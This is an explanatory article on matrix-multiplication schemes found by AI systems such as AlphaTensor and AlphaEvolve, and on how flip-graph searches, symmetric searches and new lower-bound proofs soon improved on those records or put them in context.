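# AI-discovered algorithmic records that were soon beaten

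## What a record shows and what it cannot show

Since 2022, artificial-intelligence systems have found algorithms and mathematical constructions better than any that people had published. Google DeepMind built three of the best known. AlphaTensor (2022) looks for quick ways to multiply grids of numbers, AlphaDev (2023) for fast sorting programs, and AlphaEvolve (2025) for answers to any problem whose answers a computer can score. People, conventional search programs and other AI systems improved on several of these results within months, weeks or, for AlphaTensor's 96-multiplication scheme for 5×5 grids, days. How much a result improved on earlier ones does not show how close it is to the best possible result.

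A *record* is the best valid solution published so far for a stated problem under stated rules. The *optimum* is the best solution that exists under those rules, whether or not anyone has found it. A *proven limit* is a value that a proof or an exhaustive search has shown no solution can beat. The *gap* is the distance between the record and the optimum or, if the optimum is unknown, between the record and the proven limit.

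In a problem that minimises, such as using as few multiplications as possible, the record lies at or above the optimum and the proven limit at or below it. In a problem that maximises, the order turns round. Suppose the task is to put as many counters as possible on an 8×8 board with no three in a straight line. A row can take at most two counters, so 16 is a proven limit before anyone has placed a single one. A player who manages 14 holds a record of 14 with a gap of 2, and the gap alone does not reveal whether the player or the limit is at fault: a better arrangement may exist, or a sharper argument may bring the limit down. (On this board it is the player. Arrangements of 16 exist.)

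### Strassen's seven products

Multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers, is the clearest example, and several of the later cases also involve it. The usual way to multiply two 2×2 matrices A and B is to compute each of the four entries of the product C as a sum of two products, such as C₁₁ = A₁₁B₁₁ + A₁₂B₂₁. This takes eight multiplications, and the same method takes n³ for n×n matrices.

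In 1968 the mathematician Volker Strassen set out to prove that no method could do with fewer. He expected a difficult proof and so tried the 2×2 case first, as *The geometry of rank decompositions of matrix multiplication I* (2016) recounts, and there he failed, because a method with seven multiplications exists. *Group-theoretic Methods for Bounding the Exponent of Matrix Multiplication* (2007) writes the seven products as follows:

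- P₁ = (A₁₁ + A₂₂)(B₁₁ + B₂₂)
- P₂ = (A₂₁ + A₂₂)B₁₁
- P₃ = A₁₁(B₁₂ − B₂₂)
- P₄ = (−A₁₁ + A₂₁)(B₁₁ + B₁₂)
- P₅ = (A₁₁ + A₁₂)B₂₂
- P₆ = A₂₂(−B₁₁ + B₂₁)
- P₇ = (A₁₂ − A₂₂)(B₂₁ + B₂₂)

Additions and subtractions of these products then give the four entries of C:

- C₁₁ = P₁ + P₆ − P₅ + P₇
- C₁₂ = P₃ + P₅
- C₂₁ = P₂ + P₆
- C₂₂ = P₁ − P₂ + P₃ + P₄

The method can be checked with school algebra. For C₁₂, the products to add are P₃, which expands to A₁₁B₁₂ − A₁₁B₂₂, and P₅, which expands to A₁₁B₂₂ + A₁₂B₂₂. The A₁₁B₂₂ terms cancel, leaving the correct entry, A₁₁B₁₂ + A₁₂B₂₂. C₁₁ takes longer because its four products expand to twelve terms, but ten of them cancel in pairs, leaving A₁₁B₁₁ + A₁₂B₂₁. A reader can check all four entries in a few minutes without knowing how Strassen found the products.

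The algebra proves that seven multiplications are enough. It doesn't settle whether six would do, because a proof that six are too few has to rule out every possible choice of six products, and there are infinitely many. According to Wang (2026), in *A Lower Bound of 21 for 3×3 Matrix Multiplication over F2*, Shmuel Winograd proved in 1971 that six are too few when the formulas may use any rational numbers, and John Hopcroft and Leslie Kerr proved the same for arithmetic modulo 2. These proofs raised the proven minimum to seven, which matched the record. Strassen's method had been optimal since he published it in 1969, but nobody could know that for two years.

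### Tensors, rank and coefficient domains

A computer can search for such methods by using the *matrix multiplication tensor*. For 2×2 matrices, this is a 4×4×4 block of cells, with one direction each for the entries of A, B and C. A cell holds 1 if the product of its A entry and its B entry contributes to its C entry, and 0 otherwise. Eight of the 64 cells hold 1, one for each multiplication in the usual method.

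Each product in Strassen's list also fills a block of this shape, built from three short lists of numbers: how much of each A entry goes into the first bracket, how much of each B entry goes into the second, and how much of the product goes into each entry of C. Mathematicians call such a block a rank-one tensor. P₃, for example, has A₁₁ in its first bracket and B₁₂ and −B₂₂ in its second, and it is added to C₁₂ and C₂₂, so its block has four non-zero cells. Only the cell for A₁₁, B₁₂ and C₁₂ belongs in the multiplication tensor. The blocks of the other products cancel the remaining three. The seven blocks sum to exactly the multiplication tensor.

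Any way of writing the tensor as a sum of R rank-one blocks gives a method with R multiplications, and any such method gives a sum of R blocks. A *scheme* is a recipe for multiplying matrices of a fixed size, and its *rank* is the number of multiplications it uses. The *tensor rank* is the smallest rank that any scheme can have. Medley, Gokul and colleagues (2026) warn in *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F2* that the rank of a scheme may exceed the tensor rank. The record is the rank of the best published scheme, and the optimum is the tensor rank. A computer can quickly work out the rank of an ordinary two-dimensional matrix, but the problem is NP-hard for three-dimensional tensors, which means that no known method stays fast as the tensors grow. People therefore search for schemes of lower rank.

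The problem statement must also specify the *coefficient domain*, the number system in which a scheme is valid and from which the numbers in its three lists come. Strassen's scheme uses only 0, 1 and −1 and works in every number system. Some other schemes do not. In arithmetic modulo 2, the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0, so a scheme whose expansion leaves an extra 2A₁₁B₂₂ is correct there but wrong for ordinary integers. Reducing the coefficients of an integer scheme modulo 2 gives a valid scheme with the same number of multiplications. A scheme that needs the coefficient ½ cannot be converted this way, because 2 equals 0 in arithmetic modulo 2 and division by 0 is impossible. The tensor rank can therefore differ between domains, and a record in one is not necessarily a record in another.

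A record can leave considerable room for improvement at larger matrix sizes. A 4×4 matrix is also a 2×2 matrix whose entries are 2×2 blocks. Strassen's formulas work for blocks as well as for numbers because they always keep the factor from A to the left of the factor from B, so they never rely on xy = yx, which does not generally hold for matrices. They use seven block products, each of which takes seven ordinary multiplications, for a total of 49 instead of the usual 64. Repeating this nesting for ever larger matrices multiplies N×N matrices in roughly N^2.81 steps instead of N³.

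Strassen's 49 multiplications for 4×4 matrices stood as the record for more than half a century, and specialists came to treat it rather like a limit. AlphaTensor then found a scheme with 47, valid modulo 2 only, a restriction that much of the press missed, as the blog post *Alpha Tensor* (2022) complained. Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer, two mathematicians in Linz with their own search method, told Quanta Magazine for *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication* that they had not tried 4×4 matrices because they thought nobody could beat 49. Once they knew it could be beaten, their method found a different 47-multiplication scheme from scratch in a week. No one had ever proved that 49 was the minimum. A general formula by Markus Bläser, which Wang quotes, proves that 4×4 matrices need at least 34 multiplications over any field (a number system that allows division), which is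 15 fewer than Strassen's 49.

For 3×3 matrices, the record has stood while the proven lower bound has risen. Julian Laderman published a scheme with 23 multiplications in 1976, with coefficients 0, 1 and −1. Bläser proved in 2003 that at least 19 are necessary, and for over twenty years it remained unclear whether a better scheme existed or the bound was too weak. During 2026 the lower bound modulo 2 rose. A computer-assisted method by Wang gave 20, Wang and a second group then reached 21 independently, and Rudich and Rousseau (2026), in *Lower Bound of 22 for 3x3 Matrix Multiplication over the Integers*, reached 22. In October Tomar (2026), in *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23*, announced a proof of 23. If the proof holds, Laderman's scheme is optimal modulo 2 and also among schemes with integer coefficients, because an integer scheme with 22 multiplications would reduce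 to one modulo 2.

That proof took far more work than verifying Strassen's scheme, which takes a few minutes. Tomar supposes that a scheme with 22 products exists and looks at the first bracket of each product. Modulo 2, there are only 511 possible first brackets. Restricting the matrix A so that certain brackets become zero removes the products that contain them, but the remaining products must still carry out the restricted multiplication, which requires a proven minimum number of products. This limits how many of the 22 brackets can become zero together. Tomar listed, up to symmetry, all 75,327,600 sets of 22 brackets that obey constraints of this kind, and a computer search showed that none of them extends to a complete scheme. The proof-checking program Lean verified the argument in about 478,000 processor-hours, and a second, stricter formal proof took about 530,000 more. Tomar credits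 generative AI tools with central technical contributions, including the plan of the proof. The result is still a preprint, but the formal checking means that readers have to take less on trust than with an ordinary computer-assisted proof.

Laderman's record did not change in fifty years, and the gap modulo 2 closed because the lower bound rose to meet it. With rational, real or complex coefficients, the question remains open. Tomar gives the range as 19 to 23, but this may already be out of date, because *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* (2026) lists in its bibliography an October 2026 paper whose title gives a lower bound of 21 over every field.

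### How the three systems search

*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) describes AlphaTensor as playing a single-player game that starts from the multiplication tensor. A neural network and a look-ahead search together choose each move, which subtracts one rank-one block and loses one point. A game that reaches the all-zero tensor has produced a correct scheme, because the subtracted blocks add up to the starting tensor, and a shorter game gives a scheme with fewer multiplications. A game that runs out of moves first receives a further penalty that depends on the remaining tensor.

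AlphaDev builds programs one assembly instruction at a time. These instructions are the basic commands a processor executes. After adding each one, the system runs the program on test inputs and compares the output with the correct answer. For programs that sort three values, the tests cover every possible order. *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023) explains that the reward depends on correctness and speed.

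AlphaEvolve uses a large language model to propose edits to ordinary program code. An automatic evaluator runs and scores each edited program, and the higher-scoring programs go back into the model's prompt as material for further edits. In mathematical problems, the program is often a search procedure, and its score is the quality of the best construction it finds.

All three systems score the candidates they find, and each score is reliable for the candidate it measures. For example, a 47-multiplication scheme does use 47 multiplications. But none of these procedures proves a limit on how good a candidate could be. When AlphaDev's developers also claimed that a sorting program was minimal, that claim needed support from outside the game.

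### Choosing the best of many

A search system typically produces many valid solutions, and its developers publish the best. This selection shows that the published solution is at least as good as the others the system produced, but not how it compares with solutions the system did not find.

A million attempts can miss a better solution if each attempt is unlikely enough to find it. Suppose that a better solution exists and that each run independently finds it with probability p. The probability that N runs all miss it is then (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a million, there is about a 90% chance that 100,000 runs all miss the better solution, and it takes about three million runs to bring that chance down to 5%.

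Failed runs give some evidence about p, the chance that a run finds a particular better solution. If p were 3 in 100,000, there would be only about a 5% chance that 100,000 runs all failed, so that many failures make a higher p implausible. But p also depends on how candidates are generated, and a different search procedure can have a far larger p for the same solution. The failures are evidence only that this generator seldom finds anything better. The systems above also learn as they go, so their runs are not independent. Learning may make some solutions more likely while making others less likely if they look nothing like past successes.

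Finding many schemes of one size does not prove that no smaller scheme exists. For 4×4 matrices in standard arithmetic, Fawzi and colleagues report that AlphaTensor found more than 14,000 schemes with 49 multiplications, no two of which are the same up to symmetry. Before that, the only known scheme of that size was Strassen's, applied twice. The result showed that schemes with 49 multiplications were much more varied than previously known. The searches found no scheme with 48, but this did not rule one out, and the proven lower bound stayed at the value given by Bläser's formula.

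If the generator cannot produce the better solution, p is zero, (1 − p)^N equals 1 for every N, and more computing time changes nothing. Every search excludes some solutions, often for good practical reasons. Fawzi and colleagues limited the numbers in AlphaTensor's blocks to a short list fixed in advance, to avoid rounding errors and obtain exact schemes. With their example list of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, AlphaTensor could never produce a scheme that needs one half or the square root of −1.

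## AlphaTensor's 5×5 matrix scheme, beaten within days

AlphaTensor built its schemes using coefficients from a fixed list. Modulo 2, the only coefficients are 0 and 1, and the list included both, so it excluded no scheme. AlphaTensor still missed a better scheme for 5×5 matrices, which two mathematicians published three days after DeepMind's announcement.

The usual method of multiplying two 5×5 matrices takes 125 multiplications. In 2021 Alexandre Sedoglavic and Alexey Smirnov published a scheme with 98 that works in every number system. AlphaTensor, presented in Fawzi and colleagues' *Nature* paper of 5 October 2022, lowered the record modulo 2 to 96. On 8 October Kauers and Moosbauer (2022) presented a scheme with 95 in *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in Z₂⁵ˣ⁵ Is Still Not the End of the Story*. The string of capitals in the title gives the initials of the *Nature* paper's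 thirteen authors.

The Decoder's *Deepmind AlphaTensor record for matrix multiplication held for a good week* (2022) added the news that the record had been beaten only on 18 October. The record stood for three days, less than half the week given in the headline. The article also says that AlphaTensor cut 5×5 multiplication from 80 steps to 76, but those counts are for multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 one.

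Kauers and Moosbauer's note of 8 October contained two new schemes. They reached the 47-multiplication scheme for 4×4 matrices from the usual 64-multiplication method, taking nothing from AlphaTensor but the encouragement to look. They found the 95-multiplication scheme for 5×5 matrices by transforming AlphaTensor's 96-multiplication scheme step by step until one multiplication dropped out. Starting a search from a published solution in this way is called a *warm start*.

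Kauers and Moosbauer also tried 5×5 matrices without starting from AlphaTensor's scheme. Their longer paper that December, *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (2022), reported that their program got from 125 multiplications down to 97 and no further. When it started from AlphaTensor's 96-multiplication scheme, it reached 95 within seconds.

### Flips, reductions and random walks

Each product in a scheme has the form a⊗b⊗c, where a represents the first bracket, b the second, and c the entries of C that receive the result. A scheme is correct as long as its products sum to the multiplication tensor, so it stays correct when a few products are replaced by others with the same sum.

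The basic replacement is a *flip*, and it needs two products that share a factor:

a⊗b⊗c + a⊗b′⊗c′ = a⊗b⊗(c + c′) + a⊗(b′ − b)⊗c′

Expanding the right-hand side verifies this. The first term gives a⊗b⊗c + a⊗b⊗c′, and the second gives a⊗b′⊗c′ − a⊗b⊗c′. The a⊗b⊗c′ terms cancel, leaving the left-hand side.

For example, the usual method for 2×2 matrices computes A₁₁B₁₁ for C₁₁ and A₁₁B₁₂ for C₁₂, and both products have A₁₁ as their first factor. A flip adds A₁₁B₁₁ to both C₁₁ and C₁₂, and replaces the second product with A₁₁(B₁₂ − B₁₁), which is added only to C₁₂. C₁₂ still receives A₁₁B₁₂, since A₁₁B₁₁ + A₁₁(B₁₂ − B₁₁) = A₁₁B₁₂. The new scheme uses the same number of multiplications as the old one.

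A *reduction* saves one. If two products share two factors, they merge:

a⊗b⊗c + a⊗b⊗c′ = a⊗b⊗(c + c′)

The scheme computes the same product of brackets twice and uses the results in different places. It can instead compute the product once and use the result in both places.

Flips are useful because few schemes contain products that can be merged immediately, and a flip can create them. Take three products with a common first factor, a⊗b⊗c₁, a⊗b′⊗c₂ and a⊗(b + b′)⊗c₃, no two of which share another factor. Flipping the first and third gives a⊗b⊗(c₁ + c₃) and a⊗b′⊗c₃. The second of these shares two factors with a⊗b′⊗c₂, so they merge into a⊗b′⊗(c₂ + c₃), which reduces the three multiplications to two.

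In a *flip graph*, each point is a scheme and each link is one of these small changes. For 2×2 matrices modulo 2, Kauers and Moosbauer could draw the whole region around the usual method. If schemes that a symmetry turns into each other are counted as one, the region has 272 points and 1,183 links, only seven of which are reductions. Strassen's scheme is eight steps from the usual method.

For 3×3 matrices the graph is already too large to map. About 600,000 schemes lie four steps from the usual method, and none of the schemes found within four steps allows a reduction. The program therefore takes a random walk. At each point it checks whether the current scheme, or any scheme one flip away, allows a reduction, and takes the reduction if so. Otherwise it moves to a random neighbour and checks again, up to a set number of steps. A walk of 100 million steps takes minutes and needs almost no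 memory. The walks use arithmetic modulo 2 because it allows fewer possible factors, which makes two products more likely to share one.

For 3×3 matrices, more than 95% of walks of up to ten million steps went from 27 multiplications down to 23, Laderman's count, but none reached 22. If Tomar's proof holds, this is because no scheme with 22 exists modulo 2. For 5×5 matrices, searches starting from the usual method stopped at 97, although schemes with 96, 95 and eventually 93 were found. A search that has stopped improving therefore looks much the same whether or not a better scheme exists.

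For the larger sizes, Kauers and Moosbauer kept a pool of 20,000 schemes with the same number of multiplications. The program started walks of up to a million steps from random members of the pool and collected schemes with one fewer multiplication until it had 20,000, which formed the next pool. Starting from the usual method alone, the search matched or beat the best known count for every format with sides of up to five except 5×5 modulo 2. For a 4×4 matrix times a 4×5 one, it found a scheme with 60 multiplications modulo 2, compared with AlphaTensor's 63.

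### Why the starting scheme mattered

In the 2022 version of the search, a walk can keep the number of multiplications the same or reduce it, but never increase it. Schemes with the same number of multiplications fall into separate islands, and a walk can't leave an island that has no reduction. Kauers and Moosbauer found 64,061 schemes with 23 multiplications for 3×3 matrices, spread over 584 islands. Laderman's scheme is an island by itself because it allows no flips. Their collection also lacked some of the roughly 17,000 schemes that an earlier project had found with logic-solving software. They could not tell whether no path led to the missing schemes or whether their walks had missed them by chance.

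Flip-graph search modifies a finished scheme, whereas AlphaTensor builds each one from scratch. Starting from AlphaTensor's scheme took the search to a part of the 5×5 graph that walks from the usual method had not reached. The search found a reduction within seconds, so the 96-multiplication scheme was easy to improve by small changes. Checking for such improvements is a much weaker test than comparing the scheme with all possible schemes.

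People disagreed at the time about how much credit each side deserved. The blog post *Alpha Tensor* described the 95 as the kind of small improvement that often follows a breakthrough. A commenter objected that AlphaTensor had removed two multiplications and Kauers and Moosbauer one, that each further saving is harder than the last, and that both methods were clever computer searches. The blogger wondered in reply whether the second search would have happened without the first. For 5×5 matrices it probably would have, since Quanta Magazine reports that Kauers and Moosbauer were already looking for new schemes with their method when the *Nature* paper came out. Their run from the usual method suggests that, without AlphaTensor's scheme, they would have had a drop from 98 to 97 to publish, two multiplications short of the 95 they reached with it.

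### From arithmetic modulo 2 to ordinary numbers

The 96- and 95-multiplication schemes were both valid only modulo 2. To see whether their schemes had counterparts in ordinary arithmetic, Kauers and Moosbauer used Hensel lifting, which turns a solution modulo 2 into one modulo 4, then modulo 8, and so on.

Each step replaces every coefficient x by x + 2y, where y is an unknown 0 or 1. The conditions for a correct scheme involve products of three coefficients, and

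(x + 2y)(u + 2v)(w + 2z) = xuw + 2(yuw + xvw + xuz) + multiples of 4.

Modulo 4 the last part vanishes, so the unknowns y, v and z are never multiplied together. The equations are therefore linear, and a computer can solve them exactly even though a 5×5 scheme has 15,625 of them. After a hundred such steps, the program guesses which whole numbers or fractions fit the pattern and checks the guess in the original equations. If the first step has no solution, the scheme is not the modulo-2 version of any scheme with integer coefficients. A failure at a later step does not prove this, because a different choice at an earlier step might have led further.

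None of the more than 30,000 schemes with 95 multiplications passed the first step, converting coefficients from modulo 2 to modulo 4. One scheme with 97 multiplications passed every step and gave integer coefficients. In December 2022, it lowered the record for general coefficients to 97 from 98, which AlphaTensor had not improved.

By the end of that year, the records for 5×5 matrices were 95 multiplications modulo 2 and 97 in general. In February 2025, a scheme with 93 multiplications that works over every field replaced both. The earlier gap could easily have reflected a real difference between number systems, and 30,000 failed attempts to lift a scheme seemed to support that explanation. But each failure ruled out only one scheme, so a quite different scheme with 95 multiplications or fewer could still have worked in general.

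### Moves that add a multiplication

The first step beyond 95 was a way off the islands. Yamato Arai, Yuma Ichikawa and Koji Hukushima introduced the *plus* move, which applies to any two products, whether or not they share a factor:

a⊗b⊗c + a′⊗b′⊗c′ = (a − a′)⊗b⊗c + a′⊗b⊗(c + c′) + a′⊗(b′ − b)⊗c′

The identity comes from two smaller steps. Writing a as (a − a′) + a′ splits the first product into (a − a′)⊗b⊗c and a′⊗b⊗c. The second of these shares the factor a′ with a′⊗b′⊗c′, so the pair can be flipped, which gives the last two terms above. The scheme gains new neighbours but also one multiplication, so the walk needs two reductions to end with fewer multiplications than it had before the move. Arai and his colleagues used this move in a 2024 paper to reach 94 multiplications for 5×5 matrices modulo 2.

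Plus moves also make it possible to get from any scheme to any other. Medley and colleagues found a gap in the original proof of this, though not an error in the theorem, and gave a new proof for arithmetic modulo 2 that needs only flips and plus moves. Suppose the walk is at a scheme S and the target is a scheme T. Adding two copies of every product of T to S leaves the sum unchanged, because 1 + 1 = 0. The products of S and one copy of T then sum to the multiplication tensor plus itself, which is also 0, so they can all be deleted, leaving the other copy of T. Most of the proof shows that flips and plus moves can carry out these additions and deletions.

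In the earlier terms for repeated searches, the probability p of finding an optimal scheme is then no longer zero, but it may still be tiny. The proof's route from a scheme with 93 multiplications to one with 92, if such a scheme exists, passes through a scheme with 93 + 2 × 92 = 277 multiplications. Nothing steers a random walk along that route, and the theorem doesn't guarantee a shorter one.

### Searching only symmetric schemes

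The next record came from a search that could no longer reach every scheme. In *Flip Graphs with Symmetry and New Matrix Multiplication Schemes*, Moosbauer and Poole (2025) started from the observation that many good schemes are symmetric. If the rows and columns of the third factor are swapped, as is customary in this field, replacing every a⊗b⊗c with b⊗c⊗a turns a correct scheme into a correct scheme, sometimes the same one.

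In Strassen's scheme, for example, the rotation leaves (A₁₁ + A₂₂)(B₁₁ + B₂₂) unchanged and permutes the other six products within two groups of three. Reversing the order of the rows and columns in every factor swaps the two groups. Two products are therefore enough to describe the whole scheme, the one that the symmetries leave unchanged and one of the other six, from which they generate the remaining five.

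Moosbauer and Poole required every scheme in their search to have the rotation symmetry, or both symmetries. A flip then changes a group of three or six products at once, and a typical reduction removes three or six multiplications instead of one. The program has far fewer products to track and far fewer schemes to search.

The search cannot reach schemes without the symmetry, or even some that have it. Modulo 2, no flip can create the special product in Strassen's scheme, because the symmetries would produce six copies of it, which add up to 0. A walk can reach Strassen's scheme only if the starting scheme already contains that product. Moosbauer and Poole therefore chose a few such products in advance, built from diagonal entries, such as (A₁₁ + A₂₂)(B₁₁ + B₂₂). They completed the scheme with ordinary single-entry products and ran the search on the rest.

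This search found schemes with 93 multiplications for 5×5 matrices and 153 for 6×6. The walks ran modulo 2, but the schemes could be lifted, so both counts hold over every field. The symmetry made the lifting easier. The previous records for 5×5 were 94 modulo 2 and 97 in general. The previous record for 6×6 was 160, which came from splitting the problem into four products of a 3×3 matrix and a 3×6 matrix, each using 40 multiplications. The 153 scheme doesn't split into smaller schemes in this way.

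A search restricted to symmetric schemes, which are a tiny fraction of the total, found one with 93 multiplications after a search that could reach every scheme had stopped at 94. Being able to reach every scheme only guarantees some chance of finding a better one. Restricting the search can raise that chance a great deal if the smaller space contains good schemes, though nobody knew beforehand that it did. The result is not evidence that 93 is the minimum, because the search left asymmetric schemes unexplored. It also did not start from AlphaTensor's scheme, so by 2025 conventional search had gone below 95 without that help.

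Within months, Kauers and Wood (2025), in *Consequences of the Moosbauer-Poole Algorithms*, used the 93- and 153-multiplication schemes as starting points for flip-graph searches in several rectangular formats and improved the records for those formats. Later work, such as *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (2025), lets a search move between matrix formats.

A January 2026 copy of the University of Lille's *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm* presents the 5×5 scheme with 97 multiplications, credited to Kauers and Moosbauer. It doesn't mention that a scheme with 93 had existed for almost a year, so a reader could easily take 97 for the record. In September 2026, Medley and colleagues still gave 93 as the best known count for 5×5 matrices.

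### Faster walks on graphics processors

Medley and colleagues kept the flip graph but sped up the walk through it. The slow part of each step is finding two products that share a factor. Earlier programs use large tables for this, which suits ordinary processors but not graphics processors (GPUs), where many threads carry out the same instruction together. Recent Nvidia GPUs have an instruction that shows each thread in a group of 32 which of the others hold the same value. Medley and colleagues spread the products of a scheme over the threads, so this instruction finds possible flips directly.

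The program makes about 1.03 billion steps a second on 7×7 matrices. An earlier program by A. I. Perminov makes 2.7 million on the same GPU, and Kauers and Moosbauer's code makes 1.7 million on a single processor core. The new program found a scheme for 7×7 matrices modulo 2 with 245 multiplications, compared with 248 in the scheme Perminov published in 2025.

Starting from the standard method, the program finds a 4×4 scheme with 47 multiplications in 78 seconds on average. This drops to 40 seconds when it also searches groups of up to five products for ways to use fewer multiplications. In 2022, Kauers and Moosbauer needed a week of computing to find their first such scheme.

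Speed alone helps much less at 5×5. In five-minute runs starting from the usual method, the GPU got down to 108.2 multiplications on average, 15 above the record. Medley and colleagues calculated that ordinary processors with the same rental cost, running Kauers and Moosbauer's code, would reach about 107.1. The GPU was clearly ahead at 7×7, but in five minutes it only got from 343 multiplications to an average of 335.3, about 90 above the record.

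When it started from schemes with 248 multiplications, however, the same program reached 246 in an average of 11 seconds at its best setting. This resembles what happened to AlphaTensor's scheme in 2022. A suitable search that starts from a good scheme can improve on a long-sought count in seconds.

It is unknown how much work it took to find the 245 scheme. An automatic run found it by repeatedly restarting its walks from the best schemes found so far, and the developers did not record the settings, the starting points or the time. Anyone can still check that the scheme is correct from the published coefficients, but estimating how likely further runs are to find 244 would require the missing details.

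### What the savings are worth when nested

Applying an n×n scheme with r multiplications recursively, as Strassen did with his, multiplies N×N matrices in roughly N^(logₙ r) steps. Strassen's exponent is about 2.807. A 5×5 scheme must use at most 91 multiplications to improve on it, as Quanta Magazine noted when the record was 96. The record is now 93, still two too many.

The same calculation gives 152 for 6×6 matrices, so Moosbauer and Poole's 153 is one multiplication too many. For 7×7 the threshold is 235, ten below the new record. AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication scheme for 4×4 matrices does improve on Strassen's exponent, but only modulo 2. The long run of 5×5 records has not yet produced a better way to multiply very large matrices, though the thresholds don't rule out schemes that would.

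### The distance to the proven limit

Bläser's 2003 lower bound for multiplying an n×m matrix by an m×n one, where m ≥ n ≥ 3, is 2mn + 2n − m − 2 multiplications over any field, according to *Automated Lower Bounds for Bilinear Complexity over Finite Fields* (2026). For square matrices, this is 2n² + n − 2, which gives 53 for 5×5 matrices, 76 for 6×6 and 103 for 7×7.

| Date | Problem | Record | Found by | Gap |
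|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5×5, any coefficients | 98 | Sedoglavic and Smirnov | 45 |
| October 2022 | 5×5, modulo 2 | 96 | AlphaTensor | 43 |
| October 2022 | 5×5, modulo 2 | 95 | Kauers and Moosbauer | 42 |
| December 2022 | 5×5, any coefficients | 97 | Kauers and Moosbauer | 44 |
| 2024 | 5×5, modulo 2 | 94 | Arai, Ichikawa and Hukushima | 41 |
| February 2025 | 5×5, any coefficients | 93 | Moosbauer and Poole | 40 |
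| Until February 2025 | 6×6, any coefficients | 160 | Four smaller schemes combined | 84 |
| February 2025 | 6×6, any coefficients | 153 | Moosbauer and Poole | 77 |
| 2025 | 7×7, modulo 2 | 248 | Perminov | 145 |
| September 2026 | 7×7, modulo 2 | 245 | Medley and colleagues | 142 |

AlphaTensor's scheme narrowed the gap between the 5×5 record and the proven lower bound from 45 multiplications to 43, and later schemes have narrowed it to 40. The lower bound has stayed at 53, the value given by Bläser's formula, since 2003. The other general bounds don't improve on it at this size. Bläser's earlier bound, (5/2)n² − 3n, gives only 48 for 5×5 matrices, though it exceeds the newer one from 8×8 onwards. Amir Shpilka proved a bound modulo 2 of 3n² minus a term that grows more slowly than n². This is the strongest of the three for very large matrices, but it gives no number for n = 5 without a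 definite value for the subtracted term.

The 2026 advances in lower bounds concern smaller problems. Besides the 3×3 results, Wang mentions a proof by D'Ambrosio that multiplying a 2×3 matrix by a 3×4 matrix takes exactly 20 multiplications modulo 2. Hopcroft and Kerr had published a scheme with 20 in 1971, so it took 55 years to prove that their scheme was optimal, at least modulo 2.

These proofs rely on working through the possible first brackets, whose number grows quickly with matrix size. Modulo 2, there are 511 for 3×3 matrices, 65,535 for 4×4 and 33,554,431 for 5×5. A 5×5 scheme also contains about four times as many brackets as a 3×3 one.

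It is therefore unknown how much of the remaining gap of 40 multiplications is due to undiscovered schemes and how much to a lower bound that is too low. For 3×3 matrices, Bläser's formula gives a bound of 19. If Tomar's proof holds, the true minimum modulo 2 is 23, so the formula is four too low at the smallest size to which it applies. It may well be further off at 5×5, in which case 93 is closer to the optimum than a gap of 40 suggests. But within three years of AlphaTensor's 96, a better starting scheme, the plus move and the restriction to symmetric schemes each lowered the record modulo 2 by one, which makes it hard to believe that 93 is the minimum.

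## AlphaEvolve's 4×4 and rectangular matrix schemes

Strassen's method multiplies two 4×4 matrices using 49 multiplications. This remained the record for ordinary numbers after AlphaTensor, whose 47-multiplication scheme works only modulo 2. On 14 May 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that AlphaEvolve had found a scheme that uses 48 multiplications for matrices of complex numbers, which have the form x + yi, where i is the square root of −1.

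AlphaEvolve rewrote a program that searches for schemes by numerical optimisation, rather than writing the scheme itself. Such a program fills the three lists of each product with starting numbers, measures how far the sum of the 48 blocks is from the multiplication tensor, and repeatedly makes small adjustments to all the numbers to reduce the error. A 4×4 scheme with 48 products has 2,304 of these numbers. In Google DeepMind's published example, AlphaEvolve changed the optimiser, the choice of starting numbers, the measure of error and the range of settings to try over 15 successive edits.

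The 47-multiplication scheme already known modulo 2 did not answer the question for complex numbers, because a scheme that is correct modulo 2 may be wrong in other number systems and cannot always be lifted to them. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* still lists a 47-multiplication scheme over the complex numbers as an open problem.

The known forms of AlphaEvolve's scheme have no counterpart modulo 2 either, because their coefficients include ½ as well as i. Neither number is among the example coefficients that Fawzi and colleagues listed for AlphaTensor.

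Epoch AI credits AlphaEvolve with the first 48-multiplication scheme for 4×4 matrices over the complex numbers, but someone may have found one earlier. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) mention in a footnote to *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* that a similar result had already been announced. They appear to mean a November 2024 paper by Igor Kaporin, who used nonlinear least squares, a conventional numerical method, to look for complex solutions to the equations that define a scheme.

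### Removing the complex numbers

A scheme with complex coefficients also multiplies real matrices correctly, but inefficiently. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications with the usual shortcut, so 48 complex multiplications can require as many as 144 real ones, while the schoolbook method for 4×4 matrices needs only 64.

In June 2025, about a month after the announcement, Dumas and colleagues published a version with 48 multiplications and only rational coefficients. They did not search for a new scheme. They transformed AlphaEvolve's, using a property of matrix multiplication that holds for every scheme. Take any three invertible matrices U, V and W. Then

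(U⁻¹AV)(V⁻¹BW) = U⁻¹(AB)W,

because V and V⁻¹ cancel in the middle. Anyone with a correct scheme can therefore feed it U⁻¹AV and V⁻¹BW instead of A and B, and recover AB at the end by multiplying by U on the left and W⁻¹ on the right. Since U, V and W are fixed in advance, these extra steps only mix the entries of each matrix in fixed proportions. They change the coefficients inside the brackets, but they do not add a single product of an A entry with a B entry.

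Dumas and colleagues first use the transformation to add complex numbers to Strassen's method, which doesn't need them. Multiplying the second row of A by −i and the second row of the result by i leaves the answer unchanged, because the two factors cancel. In Strassen's method, this turns A₁₁ + A₂₂ into A₁₁ − iA₂₂ and puts i in several other places. Someone who saw only this version might think that seven multiplications required complex numbers. Mathematicians have known since 1978 that every seven-multiplication scheme for 2×2 matrices is a transformed version of Strassen's.

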